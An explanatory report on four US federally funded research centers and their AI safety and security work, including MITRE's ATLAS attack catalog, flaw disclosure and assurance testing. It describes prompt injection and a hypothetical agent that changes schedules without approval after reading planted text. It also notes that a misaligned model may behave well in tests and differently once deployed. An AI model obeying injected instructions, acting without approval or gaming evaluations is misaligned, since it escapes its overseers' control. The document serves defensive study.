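# MITRE, RAND, the Software Engineering Institute and Lincoln Laboratory in US Federal AI Safety Work

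## What is a federally funded research center, and how do these four organizations differ?

MITRE, RAND, the Software Engineering Institute and MIT Lincoln Laboratory are American research organizations that do much of the US government's outside work on whether AI systems are safe and secure. "Secure" here means protected from attack, theft and manipulation, while "safe" also covers harm that involves no attacker. MITRE and RAND are independent nonprofit corporations. The Software Engineering Institute is part of Carnegie Mellon University, and Lincoln Laboratory is part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All four are much older than the current interest in AI, and each does many other kinds of work. They share a legal form, the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which is a research body that a federal agency funds and an outside contractor runs under special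 rules. The agency, called the center's sponsor, also sets its mission and approves its work.

As of February 2026, there were 41 such centers, sponsored or co-sponsored by 12 federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026). The Department of Energy sponsors 16, including the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Department of Defense sponsors 10. Together, the 41 centers spent over $31 billion of federal research money in fiscal 2024. Their share of all federally funded research and development has grown from 5 percent in 1953 to 17 percent.

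These centers date back to the Second World War, when the government wanted scientists it could not easily hire. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's staff, which is still one of the main reasons to have the centers. Until 1967 officials called them Federal Contract Research Centers. Their current rules were added to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, in 1990.

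### The bargain

Under *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of that rulebook, a center exists to meet a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. To do so, it gets more access than a normal contract would give to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to government employees and facilities. In return, it must act objectively and independently in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.

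Suppose the Pentagon wants an outside opinion on a company's image-recognition software. A useful opinion may require the company's training data or unreleased code, which no company would willingly give to a firm that might bid against it next year. The rules try to make sharing this material acceptable by removing the research center's commercial motive. "Independence" in the regulation therefore mostly means independence from the firms that sell to the government. The center must still be open with its sponsor, and at the Pentagon's own centers, the primary sponsor must approve all work before it goes on contract.

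A center can also work for the same sponsor for decades. Each sponsoring agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time, any number of times. According to Gallo, RAND has run Project Air Force, one of its defense centers, since 1946. The rules encourage such long relationships on the theory that continuity attracts good staff and lets them learn the sponsor's problems. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center has stayed objective and managed its costs. Federal law also exempts FFRDCs from the usual requirement to compete openly for contracts, an exemption that critics have attacked for decades.

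A center may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms, and its sponsoring agreement must bar it from competing with them for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. It may work for agencies other than its sponsor only if the agreement allows it and the private sector does not offer that work.

This bar applies only to the center. *FAR Overhaul*, the government's recent rewrite of the same rules, exempts the parent organization and its other subsidiaries for work outside the FFRDC. MITRE's defense center cannot bid against a software company for a federal contract, but MITRE the corporation can when it acts outside its centers. Whether this causes trouble depends on how well the organization separates the center from its other work, and the regulation requires only that the center be autonomous or an "identifiably separate" operating unit.

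Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute have a further exception. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, a memorandum to Pentagon contracting officers, lets defense centers that work mainly as research laboratories answer solicitations for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or technology transfer. It names both organizations, but not MITRE's defense center or any of RAND's. It also withholds defense money from a center if one of its directors sits on the board of a for-profit Pentagon contractor, unless the center has a Pentagon-approved conflict-of-interest policy.

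The rules for these centers are being rewritten. *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025) records that the interagency council in charge of the rulebook issued a new version of Part 35, the research chapter, on July 24, 2025. Pentagon contracting officers have had to use it in place of the codified text since February 1, 2026. It keeps the same bargain but makes one sentence firmer: the old text said it was "not the Government's intent" that a center exploit its access to compete, and the new one says that centers "must not". In September 2026 the council proposed a permanent version, with comments due by October 19, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The latest entry in the firm's tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), is dated September 25. The tracker lists only proposed rules, with a last set still to come in 2026.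 Wiley also warns there that the proposals as a whole go further than the interim text, so the final Part 35 may differ from what contracting officers use now.

### Three types of center

The Pentagon sorts FFRDCs into three types, and the National Science Foundation, which keeps the government's master list, has adopted the scheme. Of the 41 centers, 26 are research and development laboratories, 10 are study and analysis centers, and 5 are systems engineering and integration centers.

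A research and development laboratory develops and prototypes new technology, demonstrates that it works, and passes it on to the private sector. Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute are both laboratories of this kind. A study and analysis center gives its sponsor independent analysis and advice on policy, strategy and choosing between alternatives. All four of RAND's centers are of this type. A systems engineering and integration center helps an agency buy and run complicated systems, and MITRE operates four of the country's five. Engineers at these centers compare designs, write technical requirements, specify how the parts must connect, and test whether the result performs. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021), an earlier edition of Gallo's report, adds that these centers often help their sponsors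 plan and evaluate programs that for-profit firms carry out.

If the worry is that an enemy could fool the image-recognition software with painted patterns, a laboratory would be the natural place to build the attack and perhaps a prototype defense. A study center would more likely write about whether to field the software, under what rules, and how an adversary would respond. A systems engineering center would write a requirement for the vendor to address the problem, then check the delivered product against it.

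A center's type predicts what it produces because the rules require all work placed with it to fit its purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. Over decades, its staff and equipment come to match. A recent award to RAND's National Defense Research Institute is an example. Jamison (2026), in *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order*, reports a $452.5 million order for research, analytic modeling, simulations and wargaming to support defense policy and planning, with no equipment listed. The order falls under a contract worth up to $985.6 million.

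The prediction is loose, though. Laboratories and systems engineers both test things, and a study center may write a good deal of software to run its models. The prediction is weakest for MITRE because it applies to individual centers, and MITRE's six centers cover all three types. About 83 percent of their spending falls under systems engineering, but MITRE's aviation center counts as a laboratory and its health care center as a study and analysis center.

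### Sponsors and spending

The figures below come from Gallo's report and show federally funded research and development spending in fiscal 2024.

| Operator | Center | Sponsor | Type | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| MITRE | National Security Engineering Center | Defense | Systems engineering and integration | 1,431.7 |
| MITRE | Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Social Security Administration | Systems engineering and integration | 281.2 |
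| MITRE | Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Homeland Security | Systems engineering and integration | 250.3 |
| MITRE | CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Health and Human Services | Study and analysis | 248.8 |
| MITRE | Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Transportation | Research laboratory | 163.8 |
| MITRE | National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Systems engineering and integration | 23.6 |
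| **MITRE, six centers** | | | | **2,399.4** |
| **MIT** | Lincoln Laboratory | Defense | Research laboratory | **1,360.6** |
| RAND | Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Homeland Security | Study and analysis | 77.6 |
| RAND | National Defense Research Institute | Defense | Study and analysis | 71.5 |
| RAND | Project Air Force | Defense | Study and analysis | 47.8 |
| RAND | Arroyo Center | Defense | Study and analysis | 37.7 |
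| **RAND, four centers** | | | | **234.6** |
| **Carnegie Mellon** | Software Engineering Institute | Defense | Research laboratory | **147.4** |

These sums cover all kinds of research, from radar to Medicare. No published figure separates out AI spending at any of the four, so the table cannot rank them by AI effort. It does not rank them by influence either. MITRE's centers spend about ten times as much as RAND's, but the main cost of a policy study is staff time, while a laboratory also has to pay for hardware and a place to test it.

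The table shows that the four depend on the Pentagon to different degrees. It is the sole sponsor of Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the spending at RAND's centers and 60 percent at MITRE's. The other 40 percent at MITRE, close to $970 million, comes through five centers whose sponsors run air traffic control, tax collection, health insurance and many other civilian government functions. None of the other three organizations has nearly as wide a range of sponsors, so MITRE already works with many of the agencies that now have to decide how to use AI.

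### Organizations and their centers

People who work in this field say "RAND found" or "MITRE recommends" without specifying which FFRDC did the work, or whether one did. The distinction can matter because RAND and MITRE are corporations that hold several FFRDC contracts, each with its own sponsor and scope, and both can also do work outside those contracts. A foundation-funded RAND study done outside RAND's four centers is not FFRDC work. It does not come with the privileged access or disclosure duties of a sponsor's contract, even if the same people wrote it. The spending table also leaves out such work.

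The Software Engineering Institute and Lincoln Laboratory are each a single center inside a university that does a great deal of unrelated AI research, so the university's work can be mistaken for the center's. A paper from MIT's computer science department, for example, is not a Lincoln Laboratory paper. Neither center is a University Affiliated Research Center, a separate Pentagon category of 15 institutions that must have education as part of their mission and have more freedom to compete for contracts.

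The organizations' histories explain some of the division of labor. Lincoln Laboratory dates from 1951, when the Air Force wanted a defense against Soviet bombers. Gallo says the government created it during World War II to develop radar for identifying aircraft and ships, but that description fits MIT's earlier Radiation Laboratory, which closed after the war. Lincoln Laboratory designed a network of radars and computers for that defense. In 1958 part of its staff left to form MITRE, a systems engineering center whose first job was to turn the design into a working national system. RAND grew out of a project for the Army Air Forces at the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. The Pentagon founded the Software Engineering Institute, the youngest of the four, in 1984 because it was having trouble getting reliable software.

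### Two limits from Congress

Congress places two restrictions on the Pentagon's centers that do not apply to other agencies' centers. One is a ban on establishing new FFRDCs, which has been in every annual defense spending bill since 1993. If defense officials wanted a center devoted to AI safety, they would have to give the work to one of their ten existing centers, find a different kind of contractor, or persuade Congress to change the bill's language.

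The second limit is a yearly cap on staff time, which the law counts in "staff years of technical effort". The Pentagon divides the total among its centers, and since a center mostly sells its people's time, the cap also limits how much money it can receive. Supporters believe the cap makes the department decide what it most needs and keeps the centers to work that suits them. The cap does seem to restrict how much work the centers do. In 2018, defense officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that demand for the centers was significantly greater than the cap allowed and that they were putting off work to later years. In 2016, the Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the department, found it unclear "how much rigor" went into dividing the staff years among the centers.

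A new team at Lincoln Laboratory that tests AI models for the Pentagon uses up staff years that could have gone to missile defense or satellites. But the cap on staff years covers only the work that defense centers do for the Pentagon. The same testers would not count against it if they worked for another agency, provided that the Pentagon permitted the work and no private firm could supply it. MITRE's five civilian centers and RAND's homeland security center are outside the cap, so MITRE and RAND have more room to expand than the two university centers do.

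## What does each organization do on AI safety and security, and where do they overlap?

MITRE keeps a public catalog of attacks on AI systems and tests systems for agencies that want to use them. The Software Engineering Institute handles reports of flaws in AI systems and works on measuring how far people should trust them. RAND mainly studies what governments should do about the most advanced models, and Lincoln Laboratory builds and tests AI for the military, mostly out of public view. Their work overlaps most in testing, where all but RAND study how people work with AI systems.

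### Cataloging attacks

MITRE's catalog is called ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. It began in fall 2020 as a smaller matrix that MITRE and Microsoft released with eleven other organizations, including the Software Engineering Institute. MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of ordinary cyberattacks.

ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it. A technique is a way of achieving it, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes one well-known technique, in which an attacker writes input that makes a language model act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its original instructions. A mitigation is a measure that can stop a technique from working, such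 as requiring a person to approve an AI system's actions. A case study traces the techniques used in a real attack or a realistic demonstration. A MITRE fact sheet (2023) cites one in which attackers fooled a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, causing losses of more than $77 million.

In September 2025 MITRE's ATLAS catalog held 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE's data file of May 27, 2026 lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques. A project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, supplied much of the recent material. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project expanded coverage of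 agents, which are AI systems that do things like send messages or run programs with little supervision. MITRE now updates the catalog monthly.

MITRE also grades techniques by the evidence for them, because a list this long can make every threat look equally pressing. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have made it work in an academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic trial such as a red-team exercise (in which testers play the attacker), and "realized" if a real attacker has used it.

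A defender can start with what a system does and who can feed it input, pick out the techniques that might apply, and check which mitigations are already in place. In February MITRE (2026) published a worked example on an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Its staff took four incidents from a ten-day period, all the work of security researchers rather than criminals, and broke each one into ATLAS techniques. They then put the techniques on a single graph to look for the ones that attackers rely on, which Sundar (2026) calls "chokepoint techniques" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. Blocking one of these can close several attack routes.

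The investigation found seven new techniques. MITRE matched most of the techniques to mitigations, such as limiting which tools an agent may use when it handles untrusted material. For three techniques, it had no mitigation and marked the matter as still under investigation. MITRE also uses a technique's grade to estimate how likely an attack is. The grade is a rough guide at best, because capable attackers do not publish their methods, and a technique can stay at "feasible" while somebody is already using it.

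### Handling reports of flaws

Since 1988, the Software Engineering Institute has told companies about flaws found in their software and worked to get them fixed. It does this through its CERT Coordination Center, the world's first computer security incident response team. In November 2023 it formed the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) to do the same for AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team draws on experts from across the university, and people could report AI flaws through the CERT center's existing web form.

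Both teams practice coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately, the coordinator checks it and contacts the companies concerned, and the public learns of it once those companies have had a chance to respond. AI makes the coordinator's job harder because dozens of products may run on the same model. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, says that people who report AI flaws often tell only one vendor, without checking whether other products have the same flaw.

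FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting platform that appeared in July 2026, is meant to fix this. Researchers from several institutions built it, with McIlvenny as an adviser. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, anyone can fill in a web form to produce a standardized, machine-readable report. The user then chooses where to send it: the Software Engineering Institute, a government agency, an incident database, a site that hosts models, or a developer.

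A report of a flaw to the institute goes into VINCE, the system the CERT center uses to coordinate with vendors. Staff from the center and AISIRT review the report. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and firms that have built the model into their products. They can also give the flaw a number in CVE, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, and publish a note to inform users.

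This procedure suits a flaw that a vendor can fix in the next version. It is less clear how well it works for a model that sometimes gives dangerous advice, because that fault may have no clean fix or obvious boundary. Carnegie Mellon's announcement gives no figures on how many AI reports the team has handled or how long fixes take.

MITRE runs the CVE program, under which the institute assigns CVE numbers. In 2024 MITRE also started an AI Incident Sharing initiative, through which trusted contributors exchange anonymized data about real incidents (MITRE, 2024). MITRE mainly aims to warn other defenders, while the institute tries to get the product fixed. But AISIRT also responds to incidents, and FLARE-AI's form accepts incident reports, so a company whose AI system has been attacked has at least two sensible places to report the attack.

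### Testing systems and their users

MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean, Virginia, in March 2024. The lab will examine a system at any stage "from idea to prototype to fielded system", according to MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*. MITRE's *AI Assurance* defines AI assurance as discovering, assessing and managing a system's risks throughout its life. The lab's tools include ATLAS and Dioptra, a software test platform from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

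In *AI Assurance*, Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) describe the lab's four-step process and illustrate it with a hospital robot. The robot finds a patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record.

1. Discover what needs assurance. The team studies the system's purpose, setting and likely misuse, and talks to the people it will affect. For the robot, they decided that patients and clinicians had to accept it, so even wasting people's time counted as a problem.
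2. Estimate how severe and how likely each risk is, and rank them. Two hazards stood out: the robot could mistake one patient for another, or it could get lost.
3. Test the important risks. The process calls for testing each component alone, then the whole system, then the system with users and in working conditions.
4. Reduce the risks, or restrict how people use the system. The team added independent identity checks and a separate positioning system, similar to an indoor GPS.

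The team then repeated the steps, this time identifying 58 risks and testing the robot offline, in simulation, on the physical machine and with human participants. They concluded that the risks were adequately controlled. The process also produces an assurance plan, which sets out who is responsible for what, how to monitor the system and which changes require new tests.

The robot illustrates the process well but is weak evidence that the process works. MITRE wrote the robot's software as well as testing it, the account gives no failure rates, and the team did not carry out the plan's monitoring and maintenance. MITRE's test of a commercial microscope that uses AI to help diagnose cancer was more independent. MITRE (2024) reports that its staff altered the microscope's images to imitate poor focus, bad lighting and lens faults, and that these changes caused problems in identifying potentially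 cancerous cells. The staff advised the company to refine its product before clinical use.

The lab has two rooms for experiments with users, equipped to simulate a working environment and observe how people behave in it. Its Human Centered AI Test Harness, a web-based program, records what users do on screen and automatically asks them questions. Researchers can compare separate groups or the same people under different conditions. For example, they could test whether a confidence score helps analysts by showing it to half of them and comparing how often each half accepts a wrong answer. When MITRE assessed systems that check identity documents, it identified one potential risk as people expecting the systems to be more or less reliable than they are, which might lead them to rely on the systems too much or use them too little.

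The Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) with the Pentagon's research and engineering office in 2023. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. If an image classifier works well by day and badly at night, an analyst with calibrated trust accepts most of its daytime answers and checks its nighttime ones. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said the user "has to understand the capabilities and limitations of the AI system". According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were no established standards for measuring this, and CaTE's task is to develop them. The announcement reports no results.

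MIT Lincoln Laboratory has published evidence on a related question, whether "explainable AI" methods, which are meant to show how a model reached its answer, explain anything to people. A team there collected 18,254 papers on the subject, used keywords to find those that made claims about human users, and read that set to see which included tests of the explanations on people. Only 126 papers included such a test, or 0.7 percent of the total. The team had expected 30 or 40 percent.

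The headline figure needs careful interpretation because most of the 18,254 papers made no claim about human users. Among those that did, about half had tested it. A keyword search can also miss experiments that papers describe in unusual terms. Still, leaving about half of such claims untested is a serious weakness in a field that exists to help people understand AI.

That study reviews other people's research and does not test an AI system. Lincoln Laboratory's public record on AI assurance is much thinner than MITRE's, at least partly because the work is secret. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *7th RAAINS Workshop* (2026), a meeting on AI for national security, had a track on "Trusted and Assured AI" on March 26. Laboratory staff spoke on a case study in AI test and evaluation and on security assessments of open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The organizers admitted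 only people with a security clearance to these talks, so only the titles are public. An open session two days earlier included a talk on evaluating the trade-off between performance and trustworthiness in generative AI.

### RAND's work on advanced models

RAND focuses more on the most capable models and on dangers on a national or global scale. In 2025 it formed the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) from two earlier centers. CAST's program covers the security of advanced models, AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, its possible use in biological weapons, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

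RAND's best-known study of AI model theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), predates CAST. It identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. A thief with the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The study proposed five levels of security, defined by the attackers each should withstand, from amateurs up to the best-resourced state operations. It concluded that protection against the strongest attackers would take much more investment over the coming years.

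RAND's findings on biological weapons became more worrying between 2024 and 2025. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan a fictional attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. They found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three leading models of late 2024 about a demanding laboratory task and judged that all three could guide a user through it accurately. The results are not directly comparable because the earlier study assessed people's plans, while the later one assessed models' advice that nobody carried out.

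*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assessed three ways governments could respond if an uncontrolled AI had already spread across the world's computers: destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the global internet, and releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one. None looked dependable, and the first two would do enormous harm to people who rely on electricity and communications. This was a feasibility analysis, not an experiment, but it gives governments a strong reason to prevent such a situation rather than count on a remedy afterward.

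### Where the work overlaps

| Work | MITRE | Software Engineering Institute | RAND | Lincoln Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack catalog | Runs ATLAS | Helped with its 2020 predecessor | List of ways to steal model weights | No public catalog |
| Flaw response | Incident sharing; runs CVE | Main role, through AISIRT and the CERT center | No comparable service | No comparable public service |
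| System testing | Assurance lab, for many agencies | Trials planned through CaTE | Studies of biological misuse | Military systems, partly classified |
| Research methods | Assurance process; user experiments | Measures of calibrated trust | Team exercises; feasibility studies | Review of explainable AI; evaluation tools |
| Policy analysis | Governance advice on particular systems | Secondary to technical work | Main role | Secondary to technical work |

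In *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, Ward, Stanley and colleagues count more than 50 frameworks for AI assurance worldwide but find no standard approach. A new method from any of these four organizations could become just another framework unless the others adopt it. MITRE has made some progress with the Pentagon. Kapusta, who helped develop MITRE's four-step process, worked with Pentagon officials on *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025).

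A hypothetical case shows how the four organizations might work together. Suppose a military logistics command uses an AI agent to read suppliers' messages and update delivery schedules. An officer notices that text in an outside message led the agent to change a schedule without approval.

The Software Engineering Institute would be the natural place to report the flaw. Its staff could work out whether the fault lies in the command's settings, the agent software or the underlying model. If it lies in the model, other products probably have it too, and the institute could contact their makers once the command had removed any sensitive details from the report. MITRE could match the flaw to an ATLAS technique, suggest mitigations and add an anonymous case study for other defenders. Its lab could then test whether officers using the repaired agent notice when it goes wrong.

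If the real schedules are classified, Lincoln Laboratory could reproduce the fault on a secure network and build a prototype safeguard. RAND could study whether commands should let agents change schedules without approval at all, and how an enemy might exploit dependence on those agents in a crisis.

Duplication would be clearest at the start, if MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute both collected the same incident report and questioned the same officers. Testing could also overlap, since MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and CaTE could each justify a trial of how officers use the agent. A second test would be useful if MITRE were checking a safeguard that Lincoln Laboratory designed. Two similar trials of the original fault would mostly waste the officers' time, and both would count against the Pentagon's cap on staff years.

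### Security, reliability and misaligned models

Most of this work concerns security and reliability. Much less of it deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, without any attacker. ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so a model that misbehaves without one does not fit easily into it. MITRE's assurance process could in principle cover misalignment, because its first step looks for risks of any kind, but its detailed public cases involve a hospital robot, a microscope and identity checks. The emphasis on security and reliability suits agencies that want to use AI. In MITRE's *August 2026* (2026), its chief executive, Mark Peters, presents testing as what makes adoption at scale possible.

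Research on calibrated trust has a similar limit. It helps when a system's test results are a fair guide to how it performs in use, as they usually are for an image classifier. But a misaligned model might behave well in tests and differently afterward, in which case people who based their trust on the test results would trust it too much.

RAND is the main exception, but its public work on loss of control is mostly about consequences and responses, not about detecting bad aims in a particular model. Lincoln Laboratory may do more work that is not public. Some of the security work would also limit the damage from misalignment, though it would not identify which models are misaligned. An agent that has few permissions and needs a person's approval for important actions can do less damage, whether an attacker has hijacked it or its own aims are wrong.

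## How is the work divided with NIST and the Pentagon?

NIST writes voluntary standards and measurement methods for AI, and its CAISI unit tests the most advanced commercial models. The Pentagon writes its own test guidance and tests the systems it buys. MITRE has formal roles with both because it operates NIST's only FFRDC and the Pentagon's systems engineering center. The other three organizations work mostly with the Pentagon.

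### MITRE's work for NIST

The government's master list has MITRE's center for NIST, the smallest of MITRE's six, as the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. MITRE (2025) calls it the National Cybersecurity FFRDC. That name is clearer because the Center of Excellence is a NIST program with its own NIST staff, and the FFRDC supports that program.

In December 2025 NIST gave MITRE $20 million, nearly as much as the FFRDC spends in a year, to set up two AI centers. The AI Economic Security Center for U.S. Manufacturing Productivity is meant to make factories more efficient and improve product quality. The AI Economic Security Center to Secure U.S. Critical Infrastructure from Cyberthreats is meant to produce tools that detect attacks in real time, automate the response and predict failures. NIST expects both centers to develop AI agents and get companies to use them. It also wants them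 to develop evaluations and reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI, but most of the announcement is about adoption and competitiveness.

NIST says the partnership will draw on MITRE's experience running FFRDCs, but does not say that either new center is part of one. CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* reports that Brian Abe, who manages MITRE's national cybersecurity division, spoke of bringing "all of MITRE to bear" and making an exponential impact within three years. In the same article, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that technologists often build such centers for each other and leave out the people who run power grids and water systems. His warning matters most for the infrastructure center, because a water utility can do little with a detection tool if it lacks the staff to run it.

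In August 2026 NIST (2026) gave the centers a part in the Genesis Mission, the administration's program to speed up science and technology with AI. The manufacturing center is meant to speed up the adoption of autonomous agents in factories, and NIST was discussing further collaboration. These announcements describe plans, so it is too early to judge what the $20 million has achieved.

NIST and MITRE also work together on Dioptra, the test platform that MITRE's assurance lab uses. It lets a tester attack a machine-learning model in a controlled experiment and measure how much its performance drops. For example, the tester might slightly alter the images given to a classifier, count the additional mistakes, then add a defense and repeat the attack. Open development began in 2022, and NIST released the full version in July 2024. According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for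 AI safety testing*, that version added a web interface and a record of every element of an experiment, so that others can reproduce it.

Dioptra is a joint product of NIST and MITRE. The first author in NIST's data record is James Glasbrenner of MITRE, and the record links to NIST's public code repository. In the software notice in *Dioptra*, NIST presents the software as a NIST public service. The Center of Excellence has also promoted Dioptra as its own, at an NCCoE event with one speaker from NIST and one from the center. NIST therefore publishes the software and keeps the code, while MITRE staff did a substantial but unmeasured share of the development.

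### Who tests frontier models?

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and gave it its present name in 2026. The center evaluates American and foreign models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* also asked it to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers.

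CAISI depends on voluntary agreements to test American models before release, and companies can legally decline to take part. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include other frontier companies. In December 2025, NIST said the center had agreements with multiple frontier developers for joint research and voluntary testing.

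The center has $10 million a year for this work, half of what NIST awarded MITRE for the two AI centers. The $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026 that also describes unstable leadership. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

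The center has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center had also grown closer to the White House, and that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

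Critics fear that the White House could politicize the center's decisions, or that officials could soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A larger budget would let CAISI test more models, but as long as the center publishes nothing, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had changed the results.

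Scale AI, a private company, is one outside contributor to CAISSI's work. Under a research agreement announced in February 2025, it worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. CAISSI chose the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly; the best scored about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

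None of these public accounts describes a role for MITRE, RAND, the Software Engineering Institute or Lincoln Laboratory in CAISI's tests, and a disputed NIST award to RAND does not by itself establish one. They could have an undisclosed role, since the center publishes so little. MITRE's documented work for NIST is in cybersecurity, industrial AI and test software, and its relationship with NIST does not show that it helps test frontier models. NIST also runs its own tests outside CAISI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a program that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

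Part of frontier testing has also moved toward the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, created a voluntary process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, has the leading role, and its director makes the final decision on whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The government may then ask for access for up to 30 days before the developer first releases the model to selected partners. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* accepts that adversaries could learn which attacks the government can detect if the benchmark were public, but points out that secrecy will also keep the results from many of the people who defend critical infrastructure.

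### Who sets the rules at the Pentagon?

The Pentagon's main official for AI is Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering and the department's chief technology officer. The CDAO, which develops the department's AI strategy and brings AI into use, now reports to him. So do the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial technology firms. Michael told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the reorganization would replace a "fragmented and siloed innovation ecosystem" in which organizations duplicated each other's work (Michael 2026, *On Science and Technology Posture*).

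Michael's office also writes test guidance. In February 2025 its developmental test staff issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* for government test teams. Developmental testing helps engineers fix a system while they are still building it. Operational testing comes later and checks whether ordinary troops can use the system effectively in realistic conditions.

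The guidebook starts from the problem that nobody can test a machine-learning system comprehensively. A small change to an input can produce a very different output, and the model's behavior depends on its training data in complicated ways. The developer may also change the system before testers finish. A good result on one set of tests is therefore weak evidence about conditions that the tests did not cover. The guidebook has four main recommendations:

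- Bring testers in from the start of development, because developers keep retraining and changing the model.
- Use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has certain properties, to supplement physical tests.
- Write requirements that a realistic test program can check.
- Use test results to shape how the military will employ the system, including how far its users should trust it.

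The last recommendation covers calibrated trust, which the Software Engineering Institute's CaTE is studying with Michael's office. The guidebook also draws on test frameworks from the CDAO, so both organizations influence how test teams work. But the first edition left fuller treatment of generative AI to later releases, which was a large gap given how fast the department has adopted it. Michael told Congress that the Pentagon's generative AI platform had attracted more than 1.4 million users in five months, and that eight companies had agreed to supply AI for its Secret and Top Secret networks.

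Under this arrangement, one official is responsible both for getting AI to troops quickly and for the guidance on testing it during development. The main internal check is the separate office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the services' operational tests. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half. FFRDCs could supply some of the missing expertise, but the cap on staff years limits how much, and they cannot decide for the government whether a system is ready.

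### A framework for assurance

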